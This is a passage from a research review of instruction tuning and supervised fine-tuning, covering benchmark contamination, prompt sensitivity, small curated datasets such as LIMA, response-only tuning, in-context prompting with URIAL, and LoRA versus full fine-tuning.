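To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step answers used in training. The starting model scored 66.0 per cent on the unseen half of MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems. Training on reworded duplicates of the other half raised this to as much as 87.9 per cent. The model did equally well on the half whose duplicates it had trained on, so it had learned how to solve problems of this kind rather than memorised particular answers.

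Its score on TrueDetective, another set of mystery puzzles, hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on new items in the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. Tuning on the most similar texts that weren't duplicates gave no comparable gain, so topical similarity alone was not enough to produce the improvement.

The results were different on the other two benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, reworded duplicates barely helped, and one version lowered the score by more than 8 points. This result is hard to interpret because at least 49.5 per cent of the test set was already in Olmo's reinforcement-learning data word for word. On MBPP, reworded duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half from 46.4 to 53.6 per cent, and on a related Python benchmark, HumanEval, from 55.3 to 67.0. So training on duplicates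 can improve performance outside the benchmark.

The evidence that the other gains were limited to one benchmark is fairly weak. Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24, so the puzzles may be too hard for the model to show any improvement. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic was ARC, which has science questions and no logic puzzles.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. From their search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate a given MBPP item. They then took 10,000 ordinary SFT examples, replaced 500 with MuSR duplicates (four for each of 125 test items), and tuned three base models on the result. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than models tuned on clean data.

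The rate per test item is realistic, but 5 per cent of the training data imitated one small benchmark. Ten passes is also far more than the one and a half that worked best for Nemotron-Cascade 2. Olmo 3 showed no difference on unseen items after five passes, and the later gap was partly due to the model tuned on clean data getting worse.

Comparing a base model with its tuned version partly corrects for leaked benchmark items, because duplicates in the pretraining data can raise both models' scores. Duplicates in the tuning data remain a problem because they can raise only the tuned model's score. Olmo 3's SFT data contained duplicates of CodeForces and MBPP items, and leaving each benchmark's own dataset out of the tuning data would not remove them.

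### The re-evaluation of Tabula-8B

Format practice and leaked data can both inflate the same result. Tabula-8B is a version of Llama 3 8B trained on about 4 million tables to predict one column from the others. Its developers reported that with a few examples it beat standard methods by 5 to 15 points. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) compared it with the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 50,000 general instructions, which include no tables. Each prompt contained four solved examples.

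On 119 classification datasets, the base model had an average accuracy of 47.7 per cent, compared with 58.6 for the instruction-tuned model and 63.5 for Tabula-8B. Gorla and Puduppully point out that the instruction-tuned model reached 92.2 per cent of Tabula-8B's accuracy. But the base model already reached 75 per cent of it, so comparing the two models' gains over the base model is more informative. General instruction tuning produced a gain 69 per cent as large as Tabula-8B's.

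This is weaker evidence of cross-task generalisation than it seems, because the scores are low for these datasets. On average, always choosing the most common category would have scored only 1.6 points less than the instruction-tuned model, and 9.4 points more than the base model. Instruction tuning mostly brought the model up to the level of this rule. The model may have learned to give a sensible label without learning much about how to use the other columns.

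In another 46 datasets, the task is to predict which of four ranges a number falls into. On the 26 used for the final comparison, Tabula-8B beat the trivial rule by 34.0 points, while the instruction-tuned model beat it by only 5.6. Training the instruction-tuned model on an additional 10,000 examples in this format, taken from the other 20 datasets, raised its margin to 25.8 points and closed 71 per cent of the gap with Tabula-8B. Gorla and Puduppully attribute this to familiarity with the format. However, the added examples were rows of real tables with correct answers, so they may also have taught the model something about prediction.

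Tabula-8B's remaining lead came entirely from 12 datasets of stock prices and other financial data. On the other 14, its margin was 6.5 points and the instruction-tuned model's was 6.7. Gorla and Puduppully found Bitcoin records in Tabula-8B's training data that included the prices it had to predict. In another dataset, the task was to name the weekday on which someone exercised. None of the exercise records had leaked, but 844 records from unrelated tables listed one of the dates beside its weekday.

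The researchers searched for leaks only in the datasets with the highest scores, so they can't say how common leaks are in the rest. Still, a general instruction-tuned model was a useful control, because Tabula-8B's lead over the untuned base model reflected both learning to answer and learning about tables.

### Rewording the prompt

In an earlier test, T0 lost most of its advantage over its base model when the instructions came in an unfamiliar style, but the tasks and the scoring had changed too. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) changed the instructions but kept the tasks the same. They compared 319 new instructions, collected from graduate students in the field, with instructions from each model's training data. The tasks came from MMLU and BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of language tasks.

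All five models in the main comparison did worse with the new instructions, by 2.2 to 5.6 points. Sun and colleagues describe the average loss as more than five points, but these five results average 3.8. Scores on MMLU changed little, perhaps because its new instructions were close to the old ones, but the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca fell from 32.1 to 16.4 per cent on tasks with several categories. Among Flan-T5 models with up to 11 billion parameters, larger ones were no less affected.

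On seven datasets, Flan-T5 did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. The familiar instruction asked for the same kind of output, such as a category, so the model may have used it partly as a signal of what an answer should look like.

Even harmless additions to a prompt can lower scores. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added phrases such as "without generating unrelated text" to FLAN's templates. When they replaced "text" with nouns common in those templates, the MMLU score of the 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2 fell from 53.1 to 33.3 per cent on average. With the noun "questions", it fell to about 18 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The scoring required an exact match, so the model must often have written something other than a permitted answer. The smallest model, with 3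 billion parameters, lost only 1.3 points on average.

Neither study compared the tuned models with their base models, so they can't show whether tuning made the models more or less sensitive to wording. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) measured sensitivity before and after fine-tuning. The models judged whether passages answered a search query, and they scored higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for ranking relevant passages near the top. Choi defined sensitivity as the standard deviation of this score across ten paraphrases of the instruction. Each training run used only one instruction, which was not among the ten.

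| Qwen3 model | Sensitivity before SFT | After SFT with a short instruction | After SFT with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

SFT cut sensitivity by 54 to 71 per cent in the two smaller models. In the largest, the change under each training instruction was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two changes was. Gemma-2-9B showed a difference in the same direction, though it was not statistically reliable, and Mistral-7B showed no difference in that direction.

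Wording also affects how large the gain from SFT appears. With the short training instruction, the smallest model's average score rose from 0.37 to 0.52. On the paraphrase that had worked best before SFT, it rose from 0.48 to 0.54, less than half as much. A large part of the average gain therefore came from paraphrases that the model had handled badly before.

The scoring method matters too. On a product-search task, the 8-billion-parameter model seemed more sensitive after SFT when it wrote out its answers, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels. It gave a valid label more than 99 per cent of the time, so badly formatted answers don't explain the difference.

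Choi started from models that were already instruction-tuned and trained them on one task at a time. The reductions show that SFT can make a model less dependent on wording, but they don't show what tuning on many tasks does to a base model.

### Practice as a legitimate part of the gain

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which helped runners prepare for the conditions. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. By the same reasoning, researchers should train all models on the test task before comparing them.

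Practice with formats helps users, because a person who asks for a category or a letter needs a model that supplies one. Skill with multiple-choice questions also carries over from one subject to another, which is a narrow form of cross-task generalisation. But the scores that result from this practice are not evidence of new knowledge or better reasoning.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider a broader version of this reply, that generalisation to unfamiliar tasks matters less because developers can include all common tasks in training. They accept that this may work in practice, but they want developers to say openly that they are doing it, because benchmark scores are then weaker evidence of performance on tasks unlike those in training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that models did best on standard benchmarks when their pretraining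 documents resembled benchmark examples, but that this weakened their broader capabilities. That experiment changed only the pretraining data, so it does not show whether the same trade-off occurs in SFT.

Some gains are hard to explain by format alone. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead after other models had been given practice, and MBPP duplicates helped Olmo 3 on HumanEval. FLAN's improvement on the inference problems of ANLI R1 is weaker evidence. Five worked examples didn't help its base model, but they provide much less practice than fine-tuning, and that model never received the kind of extra training that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used.

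## Experiments that change or remove parts of the training pairs

Researchers can remove or corrupt the instruction, the response or the link between them in the training pairs, then repeat the fine-tuning and measure how much of the gain remains. If the gain remains, fine-tuning didn't need the missing part. The model may still need what that part teaches but have already learned it in pretraining, for example from web forums where people answer each other's questions.

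### Definitions cut down to the permitted answers

Wei and colleagues trained one version of FLAN without instructions but tested it with them. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, avoided this mismatch by changing the task definitions in both training and testing. They used tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and a 770-million-parameter version of Tk-Instruct. For classification tasks, they reduced the definition to a list of the permitted answers. One task is to choose which of two sentences would make a short story implausible, and its new definition was just "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with a written answer, they deleted the definition.

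Models trained this way scored almost the same as normally trained ones on both kinds of task, whether they had 10 or 800 examples of each training task. However, every prompt also contained two solved examples, which often make the task clear by themselves. The result therefore shows only that a definition adds little when the model already has examples and a list of answers, not that a model can do a task without any indication of what the task is.

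Kung and Peng then restored the definitions, put one solved example with the right format but a wrong answer in each training prompt, and tested the model with correct examples. With up to 50 training examples per task, the wrong answers made almost no difference, and with 200 the normally trained model was slightly ahead. But every model did worse when the test prompts contained wrong examples, so even a model trained on misleading examples made use of correct ones in the test. It probably learned to do so in pretraining. The normally trained model's largest losses were mostly on analogies such as "soda : can, water : ?", where the answer is "bottle".

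To find out what tuning added, Kung and Peng compared Tk-Instruct with a baseline that picks one of the permitted answers at random. On the classification tasks, the baseline got 42.6 per cent right. Untuned T5 got 12.8 per cent, mainly because only 27 per cent of its responses were permitted answers. Tuning on a single example of each training task raised the share of permitted answers to 97 per cent and accuracy to 43 per cent, about the same as guessing. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52 per cent. Most of the gain over untuned T5 therefore came from giving permitted answers, but the last nine points, from 43 to 52 per cent, did not.

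Larger models gained more and used the definitions slightly more. LLaMA with 7 billion parameters reached 59.2 per cent on the classification tasks after training with full definitions and 56.6 per cent with cut-down ones. Alpaca, which had been trained on general instructions rather than these tasks, depended more on definitions in tasks that required it to write an answer. Without definitions, its ROUGE-L score on those tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, even though each prompt still had a solved example.

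The same method suggests that T0 barely beat untuned T5 on these tasks in large part because it often answered in the wrong format. Kung and Peng found that only 65 per cent of T0's classification responses were permitted answers. When they restricted it to the permitted answers, its accuracy rose from 34.0 to 51.3 per cent, higher than both guessing and their small Tk-Instruct under the same restriction.

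These experiments show that instruction tuning can work without full definitions, but not that instructions are unnecessary, since Alpaca clearly used them. Kung and Peng note that a pretrained model may already understand instructions to some degree, a possibility they did not investigate.

### How far a thousand examples go

If the base model already has most of what it needs, a small number of pairs should be enough to tune it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 pairs. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, took 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts were varied, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

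Zhou and colleagues also named the superficial alignment hypothesis. In its first form, the hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment only selects a format for dealing with users. They therefore predicted that a rather small set of examples would be enough for fine-tuning.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's equal or better in 43 per cent of cases against GPT-4, 46 per cent against Claude, 58 per cent against Google's Bard and 65 per cent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

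In further experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the model's responses from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point, while increasing the number of training examples up to 16-fold did not improve it. Zhou and colleagues also added just 30 conversations to LIMA's training set, after which the share of excellent replies in multi-turn chats, an unfamiliar format, rose from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent.

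LIMA is good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to write replies that people like. It is weaker evidence about knowledge and capabilities, because people were judging which reply they preferred. It also can't show which part of a pair matters, since every pair was intact. Zhou and colleagues found only that more examples from the same source didn't help. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, goes beyond this finding when it says that LIMA's smaller dataset improves generalisation.

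The largest replication supports LIMA's use of few examples but not its careful selection of them. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, tuned 1,070 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters each. They drew equal numbers of examples from ten datasets and tested the models on 12 benchmarks, two of them for open-ended instruction following. With 1,000 examples each, LIMA's data brought no substantial gain over a random sample from Alpaca or from UltraChat, a set of model-written conversations. For three of the base models, training on 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over training on 1,000.

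FLAN's data lowered scores on most of the benchmarks in the same experiment. The main exception was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions included in FLAN. A dataset that helped LaMDA-PT with held-out research tasks can therefore be a poor choice for newer base models and a broader set of tests.

### Tasks that reward more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that a preference for one chatbot's replies says little about skills such as mathematics. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples and scored them on benchmarks for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps of reasoning. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

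P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, for instance, doubling the number of examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. The growth can't go on indefinitely, because accuracy stops at 100 per cent, but there was no plateau at a few hundred examples.

GPT-4o also sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 training examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling as the training set grew. The later gains on these tasks therefore did not come only from better formatting.

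Raghavendra and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 problems from the GSM8K training set. The LIMA version solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems, and the version trained on mathematics solved 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o, using the instructions from the LIMA paper, chose the LIMA version's responses 84.4 per cent of the time and the other version's 0.24 per cent. On the multi-step questions, it chose the more accurate model's responses more often. A model can therefore score higher on preference while being much less accurate, though the two measures sometimes agree.

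This is strong evidence against the idea that a few examples are enough for every task. It is weaker evidence that tuning creates the ability to solve maths problems, because base models can solve many of them when the prompt shows how. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, measured 55.7 per cent on GSM8K for the untuned Llama 3.1 8B with eight worked solutions in the prompt. That score is higher than the 46.5 per cent that Llama 3 8B reached after 1,000 training problems, although the untuned model is slightly newer and the test set-up was different. Much of the improvement over those first 1,000 problems could come from the model learning to use an ability it already had.

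The experiment also doesn't measure generalisation to new tasks, because for mathematics and multi-step questions the training and test items came from the same dataset. This may explain the apparent conflict with Harada and colleagues, who averaged over benchmarks that mostly had little to do with the training data. More examples can improve a model's performance on the task they teach without consistently improving it on others.

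Part of the dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis is about what its terms mean. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never defined. Critics took the hypothesis to mean that performance on a task should level off after very little tuning, but a model could have an ability that takes thousands of examples to bring out.

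Later "less is more" studies have applied the idea to harder tasks, but their starting models and data make them poor tests of the original hypothesis. *LIMO* (2025) used 817 examples of mathematical reasoning and compared them with a public set of 114,000. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was already instruction-tuned. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three reasoning models wrote solutions to 2,125 problems, and the LIMO team kept the best 800 or so. A small dataset like this can carry a good deal of information from the models that wrote it.

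*LIMI* (2025) makes a similar claim for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). A model tuned on 78 examples scored 73.5 per cent, while one tuned on 10,000 examples from another dataset scored 47.8 per cent. The two datasets differ in content as well as size, so this comparison can't show that fewer examples are better. The benefit of careful selection may also depend on the model. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that LIMO's data had a smaller advantage over a lower-quality set when the models were more capable.

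### Responses without instructions

Leaving out the requests is the most direct way to test whether tuning teaches the link between requests and responses. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on LIMA's responses, with an empty user turn before each one. They call this response tuning. Ordinary tuning raises p(response | instruction), the probability of a response given its instruction. Response tuning raises only p(response), so the model learns what good responses look like but not which request each one answers.

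The response-tuned models still answered new requests. Hewitt and colleagues had a language model choose between each model's responses and those of the same base model tuned on LIMA's full pairs. After a correction for response length, the response-tuned models won about 43 per cent of the comparisons, while the untuned base models won less than 5 per cent.

| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B win rate (%) | OLMo-7B win rate (%) |
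|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Tuned on LIMA's responses only | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Tuned on school mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Tuned on poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Tuned on recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Tuned on short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Tuned on chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4 | not tested |

Some of LIMA's responses begin by repeating the request, which could have taught the model the link between requests and responses. When Hewitt and colleagues removed most of these openings, OLMo's win rate was 43.3 per cent, almost the same as before. Replacing the words "user" and "assistant" in the chat template with meaningless labels didn't change the result much either.

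They also tested base models directly for the link, by measuring how often a model assigns a higher probability to an instruction's real response than to a good response to some other instruction. Untuned Llama-2-7B did so 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 77.4 per cent after ordinary tuning. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5 per cent before tuning and 74.3 per cent after. A base model can pass this test without answering requests, because it may assign both responses a lower probability than, say, a list of further questions. Response tuning makes all good responses more likely, and the base model's existing ranking then favours the right one.

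An, Kim and Kim ran a similar experiment on four newer base models, using the responses from Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly, a set written by people. They used a form of LoRA, while Hewitt and colleagues had changed every weight, so the result doesn't depend on full fine-tuning. Averaged over the three datasets, response-tuned versions of Gemma 2 won 37.6 per cent of comparisons at 2 billion parameters and 40.0 per cent at 9 billion. People rated 84 per cent of the smaller model's responses acceptable, and 90 per cent of the larger model's.

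Removing instructions did clearer harm when prompts made detailed demands. On a test that breaks each prompt into separate requirements, Llama 3.1 8B met 77 per cent of them after training on Alpaca's full pairs and 69 per cent after training on the responses alone. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 79 and 74 per cent. One prompt asked for exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The model trained on responses alone separated the keywords with commas and put them before the questions.

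An and colleagues also added refusals to the training responses, without the unsafe requests that had prompted them. These models refused unsafe requests much more often than models trained without refusals. They came close to models trained on full pairs, but needed more examples. However, each refusal explained the safety policy behind it, so it contained information about the kind of request it answered.

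Response tuning shows that fine-tuning doesn't need to teach a model the basic link between a request and its answer. Instructions in the training data still improve precision, which matters for claims about control. The response-tuning result would be less surprising if pretraining had already included instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues couldn't rule this out for Llama 2, but OLMo's developers had not deliberately included any, and the two models gave similar results.

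### One narrow task, or three rules

Hewitt and colleagues then tested whether a model needs to see good general responses. They tuned the base models on pairs from a single kind of task, such as writing a poem from its title. As the table shows, tuning on four of the five tasks made the models much better at general requests. A model tuned only on school mathematics could write a reasonable answer about how US states got their names. It often ended such answers with four hash signs and a number, like the solutions in its training data, but otherwise followed their style mainly when a prompt resembled a mathematics problem.

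The exception was the model tuned on chess games, which answered almost every request with another game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all the games begin in one of a few ways, which makes the opening moves very easy to predict.

For the last experiment, they left the weights of Llama-2-7B alone and changed its output with three hand-written rules. At each step, the probability of the next token w after the text x becomes

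p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first rule makes the end of the response more likely as it gets longer. The second raises or lowers the probability of the same 15 tokens at every step. It makes the word "I" less likely, for example, because the base model tended to use it to begin mistaken refusals. The third makes tokens that have already appeared in the response less likely.

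With all three rules, the model won 24.4 per cent of comparisons, about as many as with the best single-task dataset. The win rate fell to 10.4 per cent without the rule on length, 14.3 per cent without the rule on repetition, and 16.3 per cent without the 15 token changes. The rules contain no information about what a particular request means, so the ability to respond to it must come from the base model.

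A win rate of 24 per cent is far from equal quality, and the comparison model was only a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about 1,000 pairs. Hewitt and colleagues also adjusted the rules by hand on a set of test-like prompts. They print three example responses and consider only one of them really good. Like the single-task results, the experiment shows that a base model can begin to answer requests after small changes that have little to do with instructions, but not that such changes can replace instruction tuning.

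### The variety and order of training tasks

A model with no pretraining has to learn what an instruction is from the training pairs alone, and this takes many different instructions. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, studied this with rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing one group of letters with another, and found that the number of different rules mattered more than the number of examples of each. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) reports that a small GPT-2 model, trained from scratch on a million examples in total, never learned to apply new rules when its training included fewer than 300, however many examples of each it saw. *Only-IF* (2024) uses the same kind of set-up, so it adds little independent evidence.

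Fine-tuning on poems was enough to get a pretrained model to answer general requests, whereas hundreds of rules could be too few for one that had not been pretrained. The tasks and tests are very different, but the contrast is what one would expect if pretraining supplies the general ability to follow a request. The threshold of 300 rules therefore can't be applied to instruction tuning, where the model starts with that ability.

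Variety may still improve a pretrained model's responses. Zhou and colleagues got better results from training on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions than on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something. They acknowledge that the two sources also differ in other ways. The experiments on FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct are better evidence for variety. In those, training on more tasks led to higher scores on held-out tasks.

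Most of the gain on new tasks can come very early in training. He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, tuned Llama-2-7B on Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it repeatedly on held-out tasks. Scores for overlap with the reference answers rose from about 15 to over 35 within the first 160 examples. Kung and Peng's models learned to give permitted answers about as fast, so much of this early gain may also come from learning the answer format.

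He and colleagues then changed the order of the training examples. They used embeddings to measure how similar each example was to the test set. They trained one model on the most similar examples first, another on the least similar first, and a third in random order. The loss on unseen tasks fell fastest in the first model and slowest in the second. They conclude that generalisation to new tasks depends on the similarity between individual training and test examples, regardless of how people group those examples into tasks.

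The evidence that order itself matters is limited. Partway through training, the three models had seen different examples, so the early differences also reflect which data they had trained on. He and colleagues used one base model and few runs, and their method requires the test set in advance. They also relied on loss, which was a poor guide to quality for both InstructGPT and LIMA. With longer training, LIMA's responses improved while its loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse.

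Harada and colleagues found that training datasets with low perplexity, meaning text to which the base model already assigns high probability, tended to produce larger gains across the benchmarks. Perplexity predicted these gains better than similarity of topic did, although mathematics data still helped most with mathematics and code with code. This fits the view that tuning works largely by drawing on what the base model has learned, but it is a correlation across ten datasets that also differ in subject, style and length.

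## Measuring how far a tuned model departs from its base model

If a base model can already do much of what tuning brings out, the tuned model should resemble it closely. Researchers have tested this by comparing the two models' word choices, scores on each task and internal activity. They have also measured how much information must be added to a base model for it to perform well.

### Ranking the tuned model's words with the base model

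Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the models one token at a time. The tuned model first answers a question, choosing its most probable token at every step. The researchers then give the base model the question and the beginning of that answer, and look up how highly the base model ranks the token that the tuned model chose next. For a question q and a response o₁, o₂, and so on, the base rank at position t is

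ηₜ = rank of oₜ in p_base( · | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

A position is unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is 4 or more.

One of their examples asks who created Superman. The tuned model, a chat version of Llama 2, thanks the user for asking, names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, and describes them as "two American comic book artists and writers". For the first token of this reply, the base model sees only the question. For the second it sees the question and "Thank", and so on. By the time it has to continue the phrase "two American comic book", its context includes both names. The two models then give these probabilities:

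| Next token | Base model (%) | Tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| writers | 58.2 | 45.4 |
| cre (as in "creators") | 16.4 | 3.3 |
| artists | 13.2 | 48.4 |
| authors | 6.0 | 2.8 |

The tuned model produced "artists", which is third in the base model's list, so the position is marginal. The change matters little to the reader because "writers and artists" means much the same as "artists and writers".

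Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7 per cent of the tokens from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model were unshifted, and 92.2 per cent were in the base model's top three. The chat model had been through RLHF, but two models tuned only with SFT, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, gave similar results, and in all three models 5 to 7 per cent of tokens were shifted. Many of the shifted tokens set the tone or structure of a reply, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried the facts were mostly unshifted. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, for example, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first.

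The shifts were largest near the start of a response. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice ranked, on average, among the base model's top five. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant, and that a suitable opening is enough to draw out what the base model knows. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found a similar change in the first token of answers from Llama 3 8B. The base model favoured filler words such as "the" and "a", and tuning moved probability to more relevant words.

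However, the high agreement is partly a result of the method. Much of any text is easy to predict, such as the second half of a name, so two unrelated models would also agree on many tokens. The base model is also given more of the tuned model's answer at later positions, which helps it predict the next token. The prompts differed too. In the Superman example, only the tuned model's prompt included a long instruction to be helpful, respectful and honest. Some of the shift towards polite and cautious words may come from that instruction instead of the tuning.

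### Prompting a base model instead of tuning it

If tuning mostly gives a model a style, a prompt might do the same. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt, called URIAL, that contains general instructions and three example questions answered in the style of a chat assistant. The answers open with a greeting, set out numbered points and end with a friendly summary. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and leaves the base model's weights unchanged.

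GPT-4 graded replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded them for safety. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a simple template and 4.33 with URIAL. With two stronger base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, URIAL scored slightly higher than the official tuned versions. People also compared 100 pairs of replies and called most of them ties (71 per cent for Mistral 7B and 75 per cent for Llama 2 70B). When they did have a preference, they chose URIAL about twice as often as the tuned model.

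In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. They also tested more base models, including GPT-4's base model.

| Model | Lin and colleagues, out of 5: base with URIAL | Lin and colleagues: tuned | Zhao and colleagues, out of 10: base with URIAL | Zhao and colleagues: tuned |
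|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 4.63 | 4.44 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not tested | not tested | 6.13 | 8.00 |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 4.79 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

URIAL nearly matched tuning on MT-Bench for the two models that had previously done best with it, but it fell well behind on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4. Much of the gap came from the second turn of the conversation, where GPT-4's base model scored 5.04 and the tuned version 9.03. URIAL's examples each contain only one question. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned model's 7.73. Developers had trained most of the official tuned models in several stages, so the gap isn't due to SFT alone.

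Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and SFT on the same data, with 3 to 4,000 examples. With good examples, the two methods scored almost the same on the first turn, but SFT was clearly better on the second turn. On that turn, prompted models did worse than the base model with no examples, apparently because they followed the style of the single-turn examples too closely.

Part of URIAL's success came from its settings for choosing tokens, which always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With these settings, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned version did about equally well under every setting. One effect of tuning is therefore to make good replies less dependent on how tokens are chosen.

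The examples affected more than the style of the answers. In a further test on Llama 3.1 8B, the first-turn score was 6.25 with no examples and 6.95 with URIAL's three examples. Giving the answers without the questions worked nearly as well (6.83), consistent with the finding that base models can learn to answer requests from responses alone. But the score fell to 5.69 when each answer was paired with the wrong question, and to 2.13 with six mismatched examples. A prompted model seems not to need examples that show which question each answer belongs to, but it copies the mismatch if the examples pair them wrongly.

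These results support the view that base models can already answer many ordinary questions in an assistant's style, but they provide less evidence about harder tasks. Lin and colleagues found that the open models, including those prompted with URIAL, were weak at coding and mathematics, and they suggest that tuning may still be necessary for these tasks. GPT-4's grades also may not reflect accuracy, since Raghavendra and colleagues showed that a model judge can strongly prefer the replies of a much less accurate model.

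### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) used the same token comparison in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, on models they tuned themselves, so the difference between each base model and its tuned version was due to SFT alone. They used both LoRA and full fine-tuning, on datasets ranging from LIMA's 1,000 examples to a mixture of 326,000. Their main results are for the Llama 2 family.

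LoRA changed the base model's predictions much less than full fine-tuning did. To find out where the changes fell, Ghosh and colleagues compared the first 5 per cent of the tokens in each sentence with the rest. Their measure was KL divergence, which adds up the differences between two models' probabilities for every possible next token:

KL = Σ p_tuned(w) · log [p_tuned(w) / p_base(w)], summed over all tokens w

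The divergence between the tuned model's predictions and the base model's is zero if the models agree exactly. After LoRA tuning, the divergence was high at the start of each sentence and then dropped sharply. After full fine-tuning, it was higher throughout and fell much less. LoRA had mainly taught the model how to begin sentences, and the base model's predictions largely determined the rest.

LoRA tuning changed the model less than full tuning and gave better answers. GPT-4 Turbo rated a model tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples as more accurate and more helpful than one fully tuned on 326,000. Using more data with LoRA barely changed the ratings. The LoRA model even did better on medical questions than a model fully tuned on 52,000 medical examples.

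Ghosh and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of full fine-tuning partly to details borrowed from the training data. When asked for the largest and shortest words in English, the fully tuned model gave a wrong answer that resembled two training examples, one about the longest basketball tournament and one about the smallest atom. Another model, asked what causes the northern lights, explained where to see them, as one of its training examples did.

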